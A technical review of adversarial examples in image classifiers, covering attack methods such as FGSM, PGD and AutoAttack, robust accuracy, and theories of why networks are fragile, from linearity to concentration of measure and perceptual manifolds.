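# Why deep learning models lack adversarial robustness, and what attacks reveal about how they work

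## Adversarial examples and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with each colour value shifted up or down by 0.007. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

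Researchers have since found the same weakness in networks that outline objects in a scene, track them through video, process text and recognise speech, according to *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025). More than a decade of work has reduced the weakness in some cases but never eliminated it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still count it as a major unsolved failure, since the changes that fool networks do not fool people. It is not obvious why networks that classify ordinary photographs very well break this easily, or what their failures reveal about what they have learned.

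### What counts as an adversarial example

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for every class, and returns the class with the highest score.

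The loss measures how wrong the network's scores are on an image whose correct label is known. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each quantity that could change. In training, engineers take the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each slope then shows whether a small increase in one colour value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

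Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, $y$ for the correct label, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change made to the input. In the usual definition, which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also adopt, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example for a correctly classified $x$ if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

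and the true class of $x+\delta$ is still $y$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted one demands a particular label, such as "gibbon".

The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and the norm $\|\delta\|_p$ is the ruler that measures the perturbation against it. Three rulers are common. They disagree about what "small" means, as two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show:

| Norm | What it measures | One value goes from 0 to 1 | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 |
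|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | How many values change | 1 | 3,072 |
| $L_2$ | Straight-line distance: the root of the summed squares | 1 | about 1.74 |
| $L_\infty$ | The largest change to any single value | 1 | about 0.031 |

The faint change spread over the whole picture is much smaller under $L_\infty$ than the change confined to fewer pixels, but larger under $L_0$ and $L_2$. Most work on images uses $L_\infty$, usually with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

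Researchers have no formula for checking that a perturbation leaves an image's true class unchanged. They choose a budget small enough to assume that it does, but sometimes the budget is too large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.7. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate against every attack the budget allows.

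A budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Biggio and Roli (2017) use these criteria to classify attackers in *Wild Patterns*. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge, including the trained weights. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a surrogate model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. Evasion attacks change the inputs to a trained model, as in the panda case, while poisoning attacks tamper with the data before training. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. Training on the attackers' messages raised the spam score of every word in their dictionary, so legitimate mail containing many of those words became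 more likely to land in the spam folder.

### From spam filters to image networks

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so a spammer can get past it by misspelling the incriminating words and adding innocent ones.

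Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), turned this into a general procedure for any classifier whose score varies smoothly with the input. They start from a malicious sample, compute the gradient of the score, and take a small step in the direction that makes the sample score as more legitimate. If a step takes the sample past a maximum distance from the original, they move it back to the edge of the permitted region. They tested the procedure mainly on a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it but adding content is easy, so they limited the attack by the number of keywords added. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file got past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it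 can). Without access to the detector, the team trained a surrogate on just 100 files, and the attack was only slightly less successful.

Neural networks looked much harder to attack in this experiment because their score was nearly flat across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the procedure stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the samples towards known legitimate files, and the attack began to make progress again.

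The paper that brought the subject to deep learning was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=l,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, $c\,\|\delta\|+\text{loss}(x+\delta,l)$. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and searched over the weight $c$ for a small perturbation that still produced the label. This method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, an image classification network, labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after an average distortion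 of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than perturbations chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

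They also found, more surprisingly, that attacks made against one network often work on another. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained small networks on each half. Perturbations tuned to one network caused errors on 26.2% of test images in a differently shaped network trained on the same half, and on 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. The second figure is small, but random noise of the same size gave under 3%, roughly the networks' ordinary error rate. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still gave under 3%. If the perturbations worked only because of chance features of one training run, they should not have affected the other networks this much. It was less clear at first how far this extends beyond digits. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated? (2016)* found less transfer between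 large photograph classifiers than in the MNIST results.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The L-BFGS attack is slow, because every image needs its own optimisation run. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ be its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation the loss is close to a straight-line function of the change:

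$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own slope. That is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

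The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, and finds the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker then keeps only the signs of the gradient and adds $\varepsilon$ times those signs to the image. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss against the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, this one step made a standard network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave almost linearly, an explanation that many other papers examine.

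*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss, which is accurate only close to the original image. Where the loss curves, one long step can fail to produce an adversarial example.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and checks the slope again at each. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

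$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which puts the image back inside the budget after each step. For $L_\infty$ the projection is simple: any value that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to the legal range. For $L_2$, it shrinks a perturbation that has grown too long until its length is $\varepsilon$. The ancestry in the 2013 PDF attack is plain. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, counted on the 0 to 255 scale of image files.

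Because PGD only tries to increase the loss, it could get stuck at a low local maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a test of this, in which PGD was run from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but reached very similar loss values. Based on this result, the paper conjectures that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. In some cases, this has turned out to overestimate PGD.

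### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it from above

Ordinary ("clean") accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For $n$ test inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big],$$

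where the bracket counts 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not.

Robustness is hard to verify because the prediction must hold for every perturbation within the budget, and nobody can try every perturbation of 3,072 numbers. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might have succeeded. A model's accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

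A network's accuracy can fall a lot when the attack improves. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs. The same network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Some defences widen the gap by making the gradient less useful to attacks, much as the flat scores stalled the PDF attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect, which attackers could get around. Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

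A network can defeat PGD by accident. Croce and Hein (2020) show how in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the computed probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the network looks robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and all but one were less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

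Robustness is now usually reported as accuracy under AutoAttack. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of clean images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* survey (2026), whose entries run to 2024, reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. These robust accuracies are also upper bounds.

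### What an explanation has to account for

Any theory of why adversarial examples exist has to account for the five facts below. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists all five in a table, along with a sixth from one experiment with mislabelled training data.

1. Adversarial examples exist in essentially all neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues also found them in simple linear classifiers with no hidden layers, which counts against any theory that blames depth alone.
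2. The perturbations look like noise to a person, although real noise of the same size does little harm. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible perturbation for a linear model that tells 3s from 7s, and even there a human observer could not see what the pattern had to do with either digit.
3. Attacks transfer between separately trained networks, and the networks often agree on the wrong label. A good theory should also say when transfer fails. Attacks made on an ordinarily trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network only took the hardened one from 87.3% down to 85.6%.
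4. The weakness is costly to remove. Adversarial training has to run an attack inside every training step, and clean accuracy suffers: across four standard benchmarks, Bunzel found that robust models trail ordinary models of the same or similar design by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average.
5. Robustly trained networks make more sense to people. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained digit classifier had become more localised and easier to interpret, and Gorton and Lewis cite later work in which individual neurons of such networks match concepts that a person can name.

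## Small changes that add up in high dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues gave one of the earliest explanations of adversarial examples when they introduced the fast gradient sign method. They argued that a classifier can have adversarial examples even if it isn't deep and its decision boundary (the surface where its label changes) isn't oddly shaped. It is enough for the classifier to have many inputs and a score that responds roughly linearly to them. Critics accepted the short algebraic derivation but disputed what follows from it.

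### The linear argument

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With weights $w$ and input $x$, its score is $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_ix_i$, and the label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score to

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta.$$

To raise the score, the fast gradient sign method moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Each input then adds $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the score rises by

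$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon mn,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, has a mean weight size of 0.05, and the budget is the usual 8/255. Changing one input then moves the score by 0.0016 on average, but changing all of them together moves it by about 4.8. If a logistic function converts the score to a probability, a shift of 4.8 can take the classifier from 92% confidence in the right class to 92% confidence in the wrong one.

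If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt n$, or 0.09. The deliberately chosen pattern is therefore about 55 times as effective, although both change every colour value by the same amount. This explains why real noise of the same size does so little harm, and why training on noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images with a random change of $\pm\varepsilon$ to every pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% of test digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

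Engineers build deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along the attack direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near certain template points. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

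The linear view could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If separately trained networks all resemble the linear classifier for their task, one perturbation should push them all the same way. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with only 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

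*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the strict version of the theory, in which an image and its attacked copy lie on the same linear piece. It found that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict version, but a score can still climb fairly steadily across many pieces, which is enough for the attack to work.

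### Tilted decision boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the shift $w\cdot\delta$ grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score $w\cdot x$, provided the weights and pixels keep their usual sizes, so the ratio between them need not change. A shift of 4.8 is enough to flip the decision of a classifier whose scores are typically around 2, but not of one whose scores are typically around 100.

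They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gives over 50 times as many pixels. Linear support vector machines had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an $L_2$ perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about the same change per pixel. The perturbations looked equally strong to the eye.

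Tanay and Griffin also built a problem with 10,000 input dimensions on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

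So linearity and many inputs are not sufficient, and Tanay and Griffin proposed that the angle of the boundary matters. Imagine points on a sheet of paper lying flat on a table, with one class on the left and the other on the right. A vertical wall between them separates the classes. Now tilt the wall until it is almost flat, keeping the line where it cuts the paper fixed. Every point keeps its label, but the wall now passes just above the points on one side and just below those on the other. If the wall tilts by an angle $\theta$, each point's distance to it shrinks from $d$ to

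$$d'=d\cos\theta,$$

and a small vertical step is enough to cross it. Ordinary test images lie on the paper, so they do not reveal the problem.

The same effect occurs when the data are only nearly flat. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but it cuts their typical distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

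Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that no sensible boundary could classify every training image correctly. A support vector machine that was allowed some training errors learned a boundary close to the good one. When the machine had to fit every image, its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle, using directions in which the data barely varied. Although this second classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were faint, fine-grained patterns like those that fool GoogLeNet. On MNIST, regularisation (a penalty that discourages the classifier from fitting every training image) also controlled the tilt.

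They suspected that deep networks suffer from a curved version of this tilt, but said they did not know how to regularise deep networks to prevent it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Overfitting is the weaker part of the account because it does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected that models that each overfit in their own way should not give the same wrong labels. They might do so if the low-variance directions carried real information about the class.

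### Networks with random weights

Small perturbations also change the output of an untrained network, which cannot have overfitted because it has not been fitted to any data. Its labels are arbitrary, so they cannot be wrong, but comparing the size of the output with the size of its gradient still shows how far an input must move before the output changes sign.

Take a linear function with $n$ random weights of variance $1/n$, and an input whose values are each about 1 in size. The input's length $\|x\|$ is then about $\sqrt n$. The output is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. The gradient is the list of weights itself, and its length is also about 1. A step of length 1 along the gradient or against it is therefore enough to flip the sign:

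$$\text{distance}\approx\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\approx\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 3,072 inputs, this is 1.8% of the input's length. Random noise is harmless because its effects on the output mostly cancel out. The same kind of cancellation keeps the output itself small, but the effects of a step along the gradient add up.

The same reasoning works for a deep network if its gradient is not too small and does not change too quickly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. With high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$, the gradient's length is at least some constant $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. If an attacker follows the gradient for that distance,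 the slope stays at least $2C/3$, so the output changes by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to cross zero.

Earlier theorems of this kind covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended them to convolutional networks with a geometric proof that does not provide a way to find the perturbation. For networks with odd activations (functions such as tanh, where reversing the input's sign reverses the output's), the perturbation is at most $\tau/\sqrt{c-2}$ times the input's length, with probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. Here $c$ is the number of channels, meaning the number of values stored at each position of the input.

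| | Daniely, odd activations | Daniely, ReLU | Daniely and Mehalel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Any | Constant | Constant |
| What must be random | The first layer, which is convolutional | Every layer | Every layer |
| Other assumptions | An even number of input channels | Channel counts that grow faster than the logarithm of the input size | Smooth activations, so not ReLU; channel counts that do not rise much between layers and are at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions |
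| Perturbation, relative to input length | Order $1/\sqrt c$ | Order $1/\sqrt c$, up to a logarithmic factor | Order $1/\sqrt n$, if most inputs are not close to zero |
| Does one gradient step find it? | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, with probability at least 0.95 |

The 2026 perturbation is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order. But neither paper gives a useful figure for an actual photograph. Daniely's probability is above zero only when $\tau$ exceeds about 4.7, and because a colour image has only three channels, the bound then allows a perturbation larger than the image itself. Daniely and Mehalel's bound depends on all $n$ inputs, but it has unspecified constants and needs more channels as images get larger. None of these theorems covers trained networks.

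### Concentration of measure

A broader argument, based on the geometry of spheres, applies to any classifier that makes some errors. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, it begins only about 10% of the way, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A typical point is therefore close to the cap. Of all regions covering 1% of the surface, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. So if a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, most points must have an error nearby, wherever those errors are.

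Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this on a problem where the correct label is always known. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that puts the point back on its own sphere after each step, so the correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

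They then proved that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the formula gives 0.10. To double this distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate to about two in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the measured distances were all close to this limit.

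A classifier can escape the limit on this problem by making no errors. One of the three designs, a simple network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points. After only a million, its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its 500 axes, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points because the mistakes along different axes averaged out. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust solution, based on distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about $\sqrt2$ apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther apart. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between limits that follow from a classifier's errors and limits that apply even to a perfect classifier.

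*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument beyond spheres. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. A space is concentrated if $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows. The paper proves that if the error rate $\mu$ is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error, and at least $1-\alpha(b_2)$ of all inputs lie within $b_1+b_2$ of one.

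The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs were farther than $b_1$ from every error. All but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space would then lie within $b_1$ of those inputs. But the errors take up more than a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space, so at least one error would be within $b_1$ of one of those inputs. More than half of the inputs must therefore be within $b_1$ of an error, and the definition of $\alpha$ gives the rest of the theorem. In many standard spaces, including the sphere, $\alpha(b)$ is at most $k_1e^{-k_2b^2n}$ for some constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. With a fixed error rate, most points are then within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of an error.

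Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the assumption about errors with one about how evenly each class fills the space. Take a class $k$ whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. Let $V_k$ be the highest density of the class compared with an even spread, so that $V_k=1$ for a perfectly even class. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label, with probability at least

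$$1-V_k\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\varepsilon^2\right).$$

Images fit better in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. There the $L_2$ version of the theorem gives a probability of at least

$$1-U_k\,\frac{\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_k$ is the highest density of the class. For a class that fills the cube evenly, $U_k=1$, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for over 99.9% of its members, although the cube's diagonal is 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

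The theorem counts any nearby point with another label as an adversarial example, even if the true class has changed too. If two classes each filled half of a high-dimensional sphere, the theorem's conclusion would hold even for a perfect classifier, because nearly all points would lie near the true border between them. Applying the theorem to photographs requires the added assumption that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is too small to change what the picture shows.

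### Errors under random noise

These theorems need to know how the data are distributed, and nobody knows the distribution of natural images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided part of the problem by adding noise with a known distribution to real images. If the decision boundary is flat, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each value causes a fraction $\mu$ of errors, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

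$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. A typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt n = 5.54$ away, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues then checked whether real networks behave this way. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31 away from the original photograph. An attack that could use any wrong label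 found a much closer error, at 0.024.

A theorem shows that, for any boundary, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, and a flat boundary is the best possible case. The five models that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this maximum distance, so their noisy images could become much more robust only if the models made fewer errors in noise. The theorem does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error, and an adversarially trained network kept errors farther from clean images than a flat boundary would at the same error rate in noise.

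A network that makes occasional errors in heavy noise will usually also have errors very close to the clean image, so adversarial examples do not require a strangely shaped boundary. This does not explain why networks make those errors, and Ford and colleagues note that networks perform well below human level on noisy images.

### Whether real images fit the theory

Real images do not fill the cube evenly. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and most settings of the pixels look like static. The guarantee for the cube weakens quickly as a class becomes more concentrated. If a class filled only a smaller cube with half the side length, its density in 3,072 dimensions would be $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 18. A change of 8/255 to every value has a length of only 1.74. For an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the simple form of the theorem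 gives a negative probability even if the class is spread uniformly over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their result is weak for $L_\infty$ on the cube.

They also found that the number of pixels is not the main factor in robustness. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier is equally robust on the large and small images if the $L_2$ budget grows in proportion to the image's side length. But ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool on the larger images, which suggests a weakness in training. They also compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost as many inputs. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which spread over more of the space of possible images.

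Gilmer and colleagues estimated how far a classifier's errors could be from real images. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST images by cutting off one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59, so a classifier whose errors formed the set would be very robust. The network they trained had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Errors on MNIST can therefore be at least five times as far away as the network's were. They made a similar cut along a direction in which the digits hardly vary. That set contained 0.01% of images but was only 0.084 away on average, which is the danger that Tanay and Griffin described. On MNIST, then, robustness depends much more on where the errors are than on how many there are.

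*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. Results from adversarial training support that view. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey withstands AutoAttack on about three-quarters of images, while an ordinary network fails on all of them.

Human vision is further evidence against a law that puts an error next to nearly every image for any imperfect classifier. People also misclassify some images, so the law would apply to them too, yet they still see the perturbed panda as a panda. The comparison is not quite fair, because attackers computed those perturbations from the networks' gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Tanay and Griffin suggested challenging anyone worried about adversarial examples for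 humans to generate them.

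## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

A classifier must label every possible image, and almost all of them look like television static. Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because the region they confidently label "cat" is so large that it passes close to every photograph of a dog. The shape of this region depends on how engineers train the network, whereas the concentration-of-measure theorems depend on the number of inputs, which is fixed.

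### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown that networks confidently label images that mean nothing to people. Its evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in some class. Starting from random pixels, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that a small MNIST network labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

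AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though static reached 99% for 45 classes. Images made of regular, repeating patterns reached a median of 88.11%. Following the gradient of a class's probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained both networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this cut the median confidence for newly evolved patterns to 11.7%, but on MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. They argued that training only teaches a network to separate the classes. The boundaries it learns divide up all of image space, so a class can cover far more of it than its training images do.

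People can see some of what the networks respond to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the machine's label, even for images that look like static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and reports that agreement was close to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

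### Measuring a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that it assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values, $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. The procedure for sampling from this set starts with an image of uniform random noise, takes steps that increase $\ln p(c\mid x)$, clips the pixel values to the legal range after each step, and stops when the probability passes 0.9. It resembles PGD with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

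They then estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along $D$ perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix):

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio equals $k$ if the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

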